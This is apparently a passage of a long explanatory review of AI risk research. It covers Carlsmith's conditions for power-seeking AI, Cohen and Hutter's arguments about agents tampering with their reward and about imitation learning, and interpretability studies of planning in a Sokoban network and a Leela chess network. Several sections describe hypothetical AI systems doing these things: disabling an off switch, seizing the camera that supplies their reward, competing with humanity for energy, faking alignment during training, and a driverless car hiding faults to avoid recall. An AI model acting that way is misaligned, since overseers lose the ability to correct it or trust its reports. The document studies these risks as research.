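Carlsmith sets three conditions for the kind of AI system he thinks could seize power from people. The system must have advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It must do agentic planning, making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world. Finally, it must have strategic awareness, meaning that the models it plans with represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. The term implies nothing about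 consciousness.

To make strategic awareness more concrete, Carlsmith suggests that the system's world model should be able to predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. In the off-switch example, an agent can disable the switch deliberately only if its model can make the second prediction.

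AlphaGo meets the condition of agentic planning because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. It lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game of Go. Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars have strategic awareness either, since he understands them to combine map-like route planning with short-term predictions of what will happen on the road. He does not count a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request as an agentic planner unless it uses plans to choose outputs that promote its own objectives.

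Strategic awareness therefore requires a system to use its knowledge when it plans. Today's language models can discuss computing power and off switches fluently, so they seem to have much of the necessary knowledge. It is harder to establish whether they use it when choosing their own actions.

Bengio and colleagues also give three conditions: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, or possible actions. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the danger, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Carlsmith does not require any particular set of possible actions, so a system that only answers questions can count as an agentic planner. The two accounts are closer than this suggests, because Carlsmith's advanced capabilities include hacking and persuasion, which could give a system with few direct actions a way to obtain more.

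Carlsmith is unsure how widely developers will build systems that meet all three conditions. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require strategic awareness, and the risk itself might discourage developers. But many valuable tasks benefit from planning with a broad world model, and training such a planner may be the most efficient way to automate them. In 2021 he estimated a probability of about 65% that building these systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. He put the probability that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls these estimates subjective and unstable.

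### Controlling the reward

In the off-switch example, the agent earns points for working. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would also interfere with how it receives its reward. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

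In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and chooses actions to maximize it. Everything the agent has experienced fits two explanations of its reward, which may equal either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. When it does, it receives the number on the paper as its reward, and from then on it tries to control what the camera sees instead of improving the world.

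An agent loses little by running the test if it has enough time left to benefit from the result. Suppose the box shows 0.6 at every step and the agent considers both explanations equally likely. Putting up a piece of paper marked 1 takes one step, in which the agent gives up a reward of 0.6. If the reward follows the camera, the agent gains 0.4 on each later step, and otherwise it gains nothing. With N steps left, its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × N, or 0.2N. This exceeds the 0.6 it gave up when N is more than 3.

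Cohen and Hutter then extend the agent's plans from a box, a camera and a piece of paper to the whole planet. The agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, which makes it slightly more likely that the camera will see a 1 forever. It would therefore compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people would have no energy left for things like growing food. This step assumes that an agent could gain that much power and would beat people in a direct contest.

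The argument also depends on the agent planning to maximize its reward, which the CoinRun agent did not appear to do. The argument is more persuasive for a system that deliberately predicts its reward and chooses actions accordingly. Even then, the agent's world model must include the equipment that delivers the reward, and the agent must be able to affect that equipment. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments could perhaps ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

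### Whether a learned planner would model the planet or only its computer

A system can know a great deal about the world without representing its own effects on it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use this distinction to defend imitation learners, which are systems trained to predict what a person would do. They are responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He argues that a system may need an internal part that decides what to pay attention to if it is to predict people very well. This part would be a small planner with the goal of accurate prediction, and it would try to gain control over people because that would help with most goals.

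Cohen and Hutter ask how this internal planner would model the consequences of its own actions. They compare two possibilities:

- **Model M:** The planner's actions affect a computer on Earth, and through it they may affect the rest of the planet.
- **Model N:** The planner's actions affect only the current computation, which ends when the system outputs a prediction.

Both models represent the outside world in detail, because the planner needs that detail to predict people. Only Model M also represents how the planner's own actions change that world. Engineers build computers so that a calculation has no noticeable effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. Model N therefore fits all the planner's past experience, and Cohen and Hutter expect training to favour it because it is simpler.

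Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires extra complexity, even though a good model of Earth already contains the computer. Their reason is that a planner has to compare actions it might take, while Earth contains only the actions it does take. To plan with a model of Earth, it would need an additional rule for changing the state of one particular computer to match each action under consideration.

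Real computers do have side channels, which are unintended ways for a computation to affect the outside world, for example through heat or radio signals. If the planner noticed such an effect, Model N would no longer fit its experience. Cohen and Hutter reply that the effect would have to happen a first time before the planner could notice it. Hardware is robust enough to make an accidental first time very unlikely, and a planner that uses Model N has no reason to look for a side channel on purpose. Such a planner is in much the same position as the agent whose world model omits the off switch, even if it could answer questions about off switches correctly.

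Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own objective later. An internal planner's model of the world need not extend past the next change to the weights, so its objective need not either. They also argue that, during training, a deceptive planner would do nothing useful except approve the output of whichever part of the network imitates people. That requires no planning, so training should tend to remove the planner or put its part of the network to better use. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

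In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that imitation is especially likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, because human decisions come from planning and a system that imitates them well should reproduce something like the planning process. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner copied from people would plan as people do, and that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a poor imitation. However, nobody has ever had the abilities that such a system might have, so history is weak evidence of what people would do with them.

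AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* also argues that systems built mainly by imitation will probably have roughly human goals, and finds that language models mostly do in conversation. This makes an alien objective less likely, but Bengio and colleagues point out that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities.

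The main limit on Cohen and Hutter's argument is that it depends on how a system is trained. An imitation learner never sees its own calculations change anything outside the computer, but an agent trained to use a web browser or a command line sends commands, reads the results and learns which commands produce them. Model N cannot explain that experience. The agent's training may still teach it only about the practice environment, so it does not necessarily learn a model of its effects on the whole planet.

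This limit applies to the most capable language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. The argument about imitation therefore applies better to the predictive model that developers start from than to the agent they release.

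### Harm through software alone

A system confined to software can still be dangerous, so danger does not depend on plans reaching people or machines. Bengio and colleagues warn that restricting an AI system to the internet would not severely limit it, given what human hackers have achieved and that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. The 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face is a recent example of AI agents doing harm through software.

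Software can also cause physical harm that no plan included. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's patient records to free disk space. Its plan covers only files, but patients may die as a result. The agent's narrow world model does limit its ability to protect the result, because an agent with no representation of the hospital's staff cannot plan to stop them from restoring the records. What a system's plans cover is therefore a weak guide to how much damage it can do by accident, but a stronger guide to whether people can stop and repair that damage.

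A system doesn't need a robot body to affect people and machines. Bengio and colleagues note that even a system confined to an isolated computer can act through the people who operate it. Developers can withhold a robot arm or an internet connection, but they can't easily remove the people who read the system's output, because the system is usually useful only if someone reads it.

Longer sequences of actions make the problem worse. Osogami argues that developers can recognise and exclude harmful individual actions, and that combining a few actions is not much riskier. But nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions is safe. Renting a server, sending an email and hiring a courier are each usually harmless, but together they could move a dangerous package. The further ahead a system plans, the less developers can tell from a list of permitted actions what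 it could do.

### Keeping people out of the world model

If developers can't restrict a system's actions enough, they might try to restrict what it knows. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one participant suggests that such a system could solve important problems if its environment were small enough for people to specify the goal accurately and the system couldn't infer that a larger environment exists.

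The second requirement is hard to meet because data about other subjects can still carry traces of people. Records of chess games contain blunders made under time pressure, and computer code contains names, comments and the hours at which programmers work. A strong enough predictor might infer from them that its data came from creatures who get tired and make mistakes. Learning that people exist still doesn't teach it how to influence them. Cohen and Hutter's distinction applies here too, since a system that never observes how its actions affect people is less likely to represent those effects. Hiding people from a general-purpose language model is hardly possible, because people wrote most of its training text and much of it is about them.

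The same discussion also considers whether some valuable problems are so isolated that a system could solve them without dangerous plans. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, lists tasks that range from beating a grandmaster to curing cancer and taking over the galaxy, and asks where the danger begins. Another participant guesses that the danger depends mostly on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On that view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved at the time, because it is hard but isolated. Starting a billion-dollar company would probably require a dangerous system, because the task is hard and closely connected to the real world.

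Ngo asks about the first system able to do each task. Other participants answer that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be dangerous even when playing chess, because it might seize computers to check its moves or drug its opponent. Ngo agrees but considers this irrelevant to his question, since chess programs beat grandmasters long before anyone could build such an optimizer. The participants do not resolve their disagreement about whether the first systems to master harder, less isolated tasks will have to plan about gaining power.

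### Physical reach without a bad objective

Systems that act in the physical world can kill people without planning to. An industrial robot may fail to detect a worker, and a driverless car may misjudge a junction. These are ordinary engineering risks, and there are established ways to reduce them, such as testing, safety barriers and recalls. They can be large, but they do not depend on the machine having a bad objective or representing people as obstacles to its plans.

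Physical reach is therefore not enough for the kind of danger that Carlsmith describes. Wider reach gives a system more ways to pursue its objective, which makes a bad objective more harmful and a good one more useful. Developers connect AI agents to email, laboratories and vehicles to make them more useful.

A recall shows how the two kinds of risk differ. When a manufacturer finds a fault in a driverless car, it can take the car off the road or change its software, and the car does nothing to prevent this. Suppose instead that the car aimed to complete as many journeys as possible over several years, and that its world model included the manufacturer, the recall and the consequences of reporting a fault. Hiding the fault could then let it complete more journeys, just as disabling the switch increased the score in the 20-step task. The manufacturer could no longer rely on the car's reports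 to find faults.

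## A puzzle-playing network studied by behaviour, probes and weights

The best-documented example of learned planning is a small neural network that plays a puzzle game. It poses no danger because its plans cover only the game board. Its small size has let researchers study it in unusual detail. They started with its behaviour, then read and edited its activations, and eventually worked out much of its planning method from its weights.

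### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if the next square is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable if that corner is not a target. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may block the only corridor to another target, and the consequences may not appear until twenty moves later. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 playing area, and a typical solution takes about 30 moves.

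Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning. The network earned reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and received a small penalty for each step. It has three layers, each of which stores its activations in 32 grids called channels. The grids have the same shape as the board, so every square has a number in every channel. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its activations over from one move to the next. Its design includes neither a search procedure nor the rules of the game.

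After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of a set of levels it had not trained on. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and a network with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%. The recurrent network also handled levels with seven boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They argued that a definition based on mechanism might exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They looked for a network that could handle unfamiliar levels, learn from a limited number of levels and make good use of extra time.

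### Extra time and pacing

Guez and colleagues gave the network extra time by repeatedly showing it the opening position while the player stood still. With up to ten of these "thinking steps", it solved about 5% more of a set of harder levels, each of which a smaller network had failed ten times. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped layers did not improve with extra time.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and found that six thinking steps raised its solve rate by 4.7 percentage points. With more than 16 steps, the benefit fell slightly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the same increase, but for ten steps rather than six.

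The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the network could solve only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had none. *Pacing outside the box*, a post by the same group at the research organisation FAR AI, points out that haste may be a reasonable policy. Every step reduces the reward, so a network that solves fewer levels but finishes them sooner can get more reward overall.

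The network also learned by itself to gain time. On some levels, the player walks in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box, losing reward at each step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on the harder levels. Most began within the first five steps, when a bad push could still make the level unsolvable.

Several experiments suggest that most of this pacing is not accidental. Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the cycles that would have begun in the first five steps. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player then followed the original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these networks stood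 still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent waiting stayed roughly constant.

A reader of *Pacing outside the box* suggested that, instead of planning, the network might use the extra time to extract more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper feedforward network would.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained another copy of the network and used probes to look for its plans. For every square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, and adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely improved its predictions. The network therefore seems to store its plan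 for each square at the matching position in its grids.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets, although an arrow was sometimes missing. The paths also changed as the network ran. In one level, the decoded plan first took a box along an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer route that worked. In another, the plan changed which box would go to which target.

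Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Bush and colleagues compared this to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet. The decoded plans predicted the network's eventual moves more accurately over five thinking steps, which is hard to explain if the network was only extracting features of the current position. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

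To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. In one set, the player had to walk to the boxes, and in the other, push a box to its target. The unedited network took the short route. The researchers then edited its activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the first step of the long route at its start. Editing the last layer made the player solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for edits in random directions. Edits to the first layer had less effect on pushing, with a success rate of 56.2% against 31.5% for random edits.

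Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. They then edited the activations at thousands of moments during play and measured how often the next move changed as intended. Some edits were meant to cause a push that would have made the level unsolvable, and the network tended not to make these pushes. They therefore also calculated a best-case success rate by trying every alternative direction and counting a success if any worked.

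| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of predictions (F1) | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false predictions. The probe for the next box predicted about as well as the probe for the player's steps, and far better than chance, but editing the activations it read hardly changed the player's moves.

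The two groups seem to disagree about the player's own steps, which Bush and colleagues could control almost perfectly and Taufeeque and colleagues could hardly control at all. This is probably because they tested different levels. According to the 2025 paper, the plan for the player's steps matters only when the player is walking without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues designed their walking levels around that situation, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tested ordinary play, in which the plan for the boxes often determines where the player goes.

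Taufeeque and colleagues also found that once they stopped editing, the network usually replaced a bad plan with a better one. A network that had simply retrieved a memorised plan would have had no obvious way to do this.

The probes also help to explain pacing, which tends to happen when the plan is poor and gives the network time to improve it. On hard levels, the plan was 51% accurate at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar moments when the player was not pacing. The plan improved about 60% faster during cycles.

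Pacing is a simple example of an agent acquiring a resource that helps with its task, in this case computing time. But the network may not plan to acquire it. A probe trained to detect whether the player was in a cycle scored 31%, against 12.8% for a rule that always answered yes. Taufeeque and colleagues took this as a sign that the network does not represent its own pacing. Reward training could have strengthened the habit just because the network tended to do better on levels after pacing.

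*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) partially checks the probe findings. Du and Chung gave a team of AI agents the network that Bush and colleagues had trained and asked them to investigate whether it formed plans. The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community, without web access. Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 parts, and the agents recovered 8.33 of them on average, or 75.8%. They did best at finding plans with probes, did worse at steering, and missed the bidirectional planning. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings.

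This is only weak confirmation. The agents studied the same trained network, Chung worked on both papers, and the agents' underlying models were released after Bush and colleagues had published, so their training data could have included the findings. The other systems used the same models and did poorly, which suggests that memory alone was not enough. The 11 findings concern how the network represents, builds and follows plans, so the experiment provides no evidence about the network's goals.

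### The planning algorithm in the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) explain how the network builds its plans. They inspected all 96 channels and concluded that they could read the plan directly from individual channels, without probes. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will go right. They call 59 of the channels path channels, of which 20 are for box movements, 10 are for player movements and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for target positions and for the next move, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

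They tested this classification by preventing chosen channels from carrying information from one step to the next. The network could still recompute those channels from the current position, but it could not use them to remember a plan. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, but by only 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. To compare equal numbers, they also tried 37 path channels picked at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. Most of the network's memory for plans is therefore in the path channels, although the others also contribute.

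Editing these channels directly also gave better control than editing through probes. It changed box movements as intended in 86.3% of cases and the player's steps in 53.2%, while the best probe results were 82.5% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network turns the board into a plan by means of kernels. A kernel is a small table of weights that calculates a new number for each square from the old numbers at that square and its neighbours. The network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board, so a rule learned for one corner works in all of them. For a single row of squares, the calculation in a "right" channel looks roughly like this:

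R′(x) = f( s·R(x) + a·R(x−1) + b·R(x+1) − c·D(x) + e(x) )

R(x) is the channel's current value at square x, and R′(x) is its next value. The weights s, a, b and c are positive, and the function f keeps the result within a fixed range. D(x) is the value of a competing "down" channel at the same square, and e(x) is the board's contribution. The real network combines several sums of this kind and works in two dimensions, but the formula contains the main parts of the algorithm.

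The board's contribution, e(x), is positive near boxes and targets. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an empty corridor and its target is square 7. The player must push it right from each of squares 1 to 6, so the network needs high values on all six. The board supplies the values at squares 1 and 6, which start the path.

The term a·R(x−1) extends the path forward from the box by copying a high value one square to the right, and b·R(x+1) extends it backward from the target by copying a high value one square to the left. The first update fills squares 2 and 5, and the second fills squares 3 and 4, completing the path. Working forward from the box alone would have taken five updates. Other kernels carry a path from one direction's channel into another's so that it can turn a corner. They are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue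 straight.

The same kernel that extends a path backward from a target also prunes dead ends by erasing paths backward from an obstacle. At a wall, e(x) is negative. If a wall stands on square 4, the value there falls below zero, and the term b·R(x+1) then lowers the value at square 3, and then at square 2.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a specially built 20×20 level. A path growing back from the target went straight at a junction, turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back along the path until they weakened it at the junction. A new path grew along the other branch and met the one coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network no longer backtracked, and its plan went through the wall.

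They repeated the test on 512 levels, looking for moments when part of a path had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the path in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in the channels for imminent ones. The second figure may be lower because negative values have other uses in the channels for imminent moves.

**Choosing between routes.** If a box can go either right or down, the channels for both directions may have high values at its square. Through the term −c·D(x), each direction suppresses the other, so a small advantage grows until only one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, one disappeared from the plan within two steps. When the researchers deleted the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

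This competition would cause trouble if two boxes had to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network avoids this by keeping moves more than about ten steps away in separate channels, which do not compete. Once the first box has passed, the network transfers the later move to the channels for imminent moves.

The player's channels copy the planned path of a box, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box to push it. They also extend paths from the player to the box. Two more sets of channels then produce the move. The first picks out the next step at the player's square, and the second spreads that step across the whole grid, where the final layers read it. Editing this second set changed the move as intended in 99.7% of cases.

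The researchers trained four other copies of the network from different random starting points and found similar path channels and kernels in them. Most of these copies showed the same competition between directions. In the main network, the competition appeared within the first 1% of training.

The algorithm also explains one of the network's failures. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced its final layers, which accept only 10×10 boards, so that the rest could run on larger ones. The modified network solved some levels three to four times larger in area than its training levels, but failed on long zigzag corridors once the board reached 16×16. It failed because the values in the channels weaken as a path grows, and on large boards the path fades after 10 to 15 squares.

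The 2025 paper reports that multiplying the kernels by 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level. In its appendix, however, a factor of 1.2 solved a level of that size, while 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. The appendix is more detailed, so 1.2 is probably the right figure. Either way, the researchers used their account of the algorithm to diagnose a failure and repair it without retraining. The repair was crude, since it strengthened all the kernels that update the network's memory. Strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well.

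Parts of the network remain unexplained. It sometimes switches from pushing one box to another and then back, and the researchers do not know what triggers the switch. Moving the player by a single square can change the plan for no good reason. In one puzzle, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

### Whether the network searches

The two papers by Taufeeque and colleagues, which share several authors, reach different conclusions about search. In 2024, they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, partly because they had found no stored value for each plan. A probe could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but it probably did so by counting the squares on the planned route. They also found that the network did not generally need more thinking steps on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine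 more positions.

The 2025 paper presents the network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist, at least among systems that act in an environment. It argues that the values in the path channels both record a route and measure how promising it is, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it and the stronger route survives. On this view, the earlier search for a score stored separately from the plan was bound to fail.

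*Pacing outside the box* called the network a mesa-optimizer in 2024, before the group had this evidence, and said that locating where networks evaluate plans was still to be done. One commenter objected that Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to search internally, which the post had not shown. Another called the network one of the best examples available, and one of the researchers replied more cautiously that it was "a really good mesa-optimizer candidate".

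The later evidence answers much of the commenter's objection. The network builds several partial routes at once, removes those that run into obstacles and keeps one of the rest, which satisfies most of the definition of search that the group proposed in 2024. A few kernels do the same work on every square and at every step, so the network is also unlike a large collection of unrelated heuristics.

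The rest of that definition, that the network selects the plan with the highest value, is more questionable. A value in the usual sense predicts how much reward a plan will bring, and the strength of a path does not. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they can identify the plans and the model of how moves change the board, but they more cautiously call the remaining component "sort of a value function". They still conclude that the network is a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

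### What this shows about goals

The claim that the network's objective differs from its reward rests mainly on one experiment. The training reward falls with every step, so a network that maximized it would choose the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They wrote both routes into the network's activations, leaving a gap of two squares in each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they widened the gap in the longer route to three squares, it chose the shorter one.

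The network therefore favours whichever route connects first or, if they connect at the same time, whichever connects more strongly, rather than comparing the lengths of finished routes. In ordinary play the favoured route is usually the shorter one, because paths grow one square at a time. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this kind of easily computed proxy.

But the experiment is weak evidence that the network has a goal of its own. Both routes led to the same target, so it tested how the network gets a box there, not its goal. The researchers also had to write half-finished plans into the network's activations to produce the difference. A navigation program that returns the first route it finds has the same flaw, which isn't evidence that it has a different destination. As far as these experiments show, the network aims to put boxes on targets, as its trainers intended.

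The network also lacks most of the properties that make mesa-optimizers worrying in theory. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that it represents its training or has an objective that lasts beyond the current level. The Sokoban network is a good example of a mesa-optimizer if the term means a trained network that searches for plans by a learned criterion, but the evidence does not support the label if it implies a lasting goal that could conflict with its trainers' goals.

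Examining the weights is a more direct way to study the network's goal than watching which of two routes it chooses. Backward paths begin at targets because certain kernels respond to the colour that marks a target square. Researchers could train a network on levels where every target also has some irrelevant feature, such as being next to a wall, and then separate the two, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Even before the network made a wrong move, its kernels might show which feature it had learned to aim for. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues list this kind of check among their hopes for the work, since identifying a model's goal directly could let developers detect and correct a wrong one.

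## Interventions on a chess network

Researchers have largely worked out from the weights how the Sokoban network plans, but nobody has done this for a strong chess network, which is far larger and has to account for an opponent. Researchers have instead altered one part of such a network at a time and measured how its choice of move changes. The results are good evidence that the network looks ahead. They also show that in some positions it computes the winning move but plays a different one.

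### The network without its search

The experiments use the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's tree search. The network is a transformer, like most language models, with 109 million weights and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares on the board, just as a language model has one for each word or word fragment in its input. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares.

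*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) explains the design of Leela's recent networks. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches, so information about the immediate move must end up on those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on those moves' squares, so they looked there.

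Such a network's rating depends on its opponents. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) rate a newer, larger Leela network at 2374 without search, and they avoid calling it a grandmaster. A similar network from DeepMind reached 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess but only 2299 against other engines. Nobody has tested any of these networks in slow games.

### Puzzles that simple rules do not solve

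Jenner and colleagues did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, since even people judge many positions by feel. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line, and kept those that met three conditions:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
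- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Each player's turn counts as one move in this research, so the rook move is the third.

The selection favoured sacrifices like this one. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. Most of the effects that Jenner and colleagues report are weaker in the other 17%.

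### The square of the third move

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move, then patched one square at one layer at a time. They measured the effect as a fall in the log odds of the winning move. If the network gives a move probability p, its log odds are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

Reducing the log odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by about 0.15. This lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

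As expected, patching mattered most in the early layers at the square where the two boards differed, and in the last layers at the square where the first move lands. In the middle layers, however, the most important square was often the one where the third move lands. Jenner and colleagues found that patching this square at layer 10 cut the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, while patching the most important of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle cut them by only 0.55.

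A second experiment suggests that the network works out what a piece would do on a square it has not yet reached. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads whose patterns follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move would put a rook on a certain square, they blocked the information leaving that square through the rook heads. They left open the connection to the rook's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. These results make it less likely that the square matters only for reasons unrelated to the future move, such as being next to an exposed king.

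### From the third move back to the first

Information about the third move has to reach the squares of the first move to affect the immediate choice. An attention head called L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) often carries this information. When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest average effect.

For each pair of squares, a head has a number that sets how much information passes from one to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 numbers was the one linking the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, cut the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. It did more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together.

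This pattern does not hold in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those, removing the other 4,095 numbers did more damage than removing the one. L12H12 may be specialised for sacrifices, and its role in them does not explain how the network looks ahead in other puzzles.

### Reading future moves and future positions

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe scored every square on the board as a possible destination for the third. On puzzles not used in its training, it chose the correct square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The 92% figure is so high partly because the puzzles were selected to have a nearly forced line in which Leela could find all of the solver's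 moves.

In another experiment, researchers tried and failed to read whole future positions from an AlphaZero-style chess network. They trained a decoder to turn the network's activations back into a board, then applied it to the intermediate layers. The decoder mostly produced the current board with pieces added or removed, apparently at random. At some layers it showed legal queen moves, but not consistently. The same method had worked on networks trained to predict the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, where the decoded grids generally matched the true intermediate ones well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.93.

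The failure could mean that the chess network does not search, or that it stores its plans in a form the decoder could not read. The second explanation fits the findings on Leela, which seems to store a future move at the square where the piece will land. A network that plans this way does not need to represent the whole board again for each step. The null result is therefore weak evidence against planning, but it gives reason to doubt that researchers can decode a network's plans as a series of complete positions.

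### How far ahead the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated the experiments on the same network with longer lines. The fifth move affected the network's choice in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, had a small effect, and a probe decoded it only slightly better from this network than from a random one. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

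The network seems to use a few general methods at different distances rather than a separate rule for each, although some patterns did not fit. A future square mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square of the solver's previous move, and least when the opponent had just moved onto the future square itself. This ordering held for the third and fifth moves and less clearly for the seventh. Head L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some puzzles. It was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while head L12H17 was more important in other lines.

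The evidence is less complete for the opponent's moves. They can be decoded with probes, but patching their squares has little direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the solver's first move look worse.

Performance also falls with distance. Miłosz and colleagues tested the newer Leela network on forced checkmates of different lengths, this time counting only the solver's moves:

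| Solver's moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The network had to play every move of the solution correctly, so longer puzzles also gave it more chances to make a mistake. It computes each move from scratch, and may play the correct first move of a five-move checkmate because that move looks promising, without calculating as far as the checkmate.

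### One line or several

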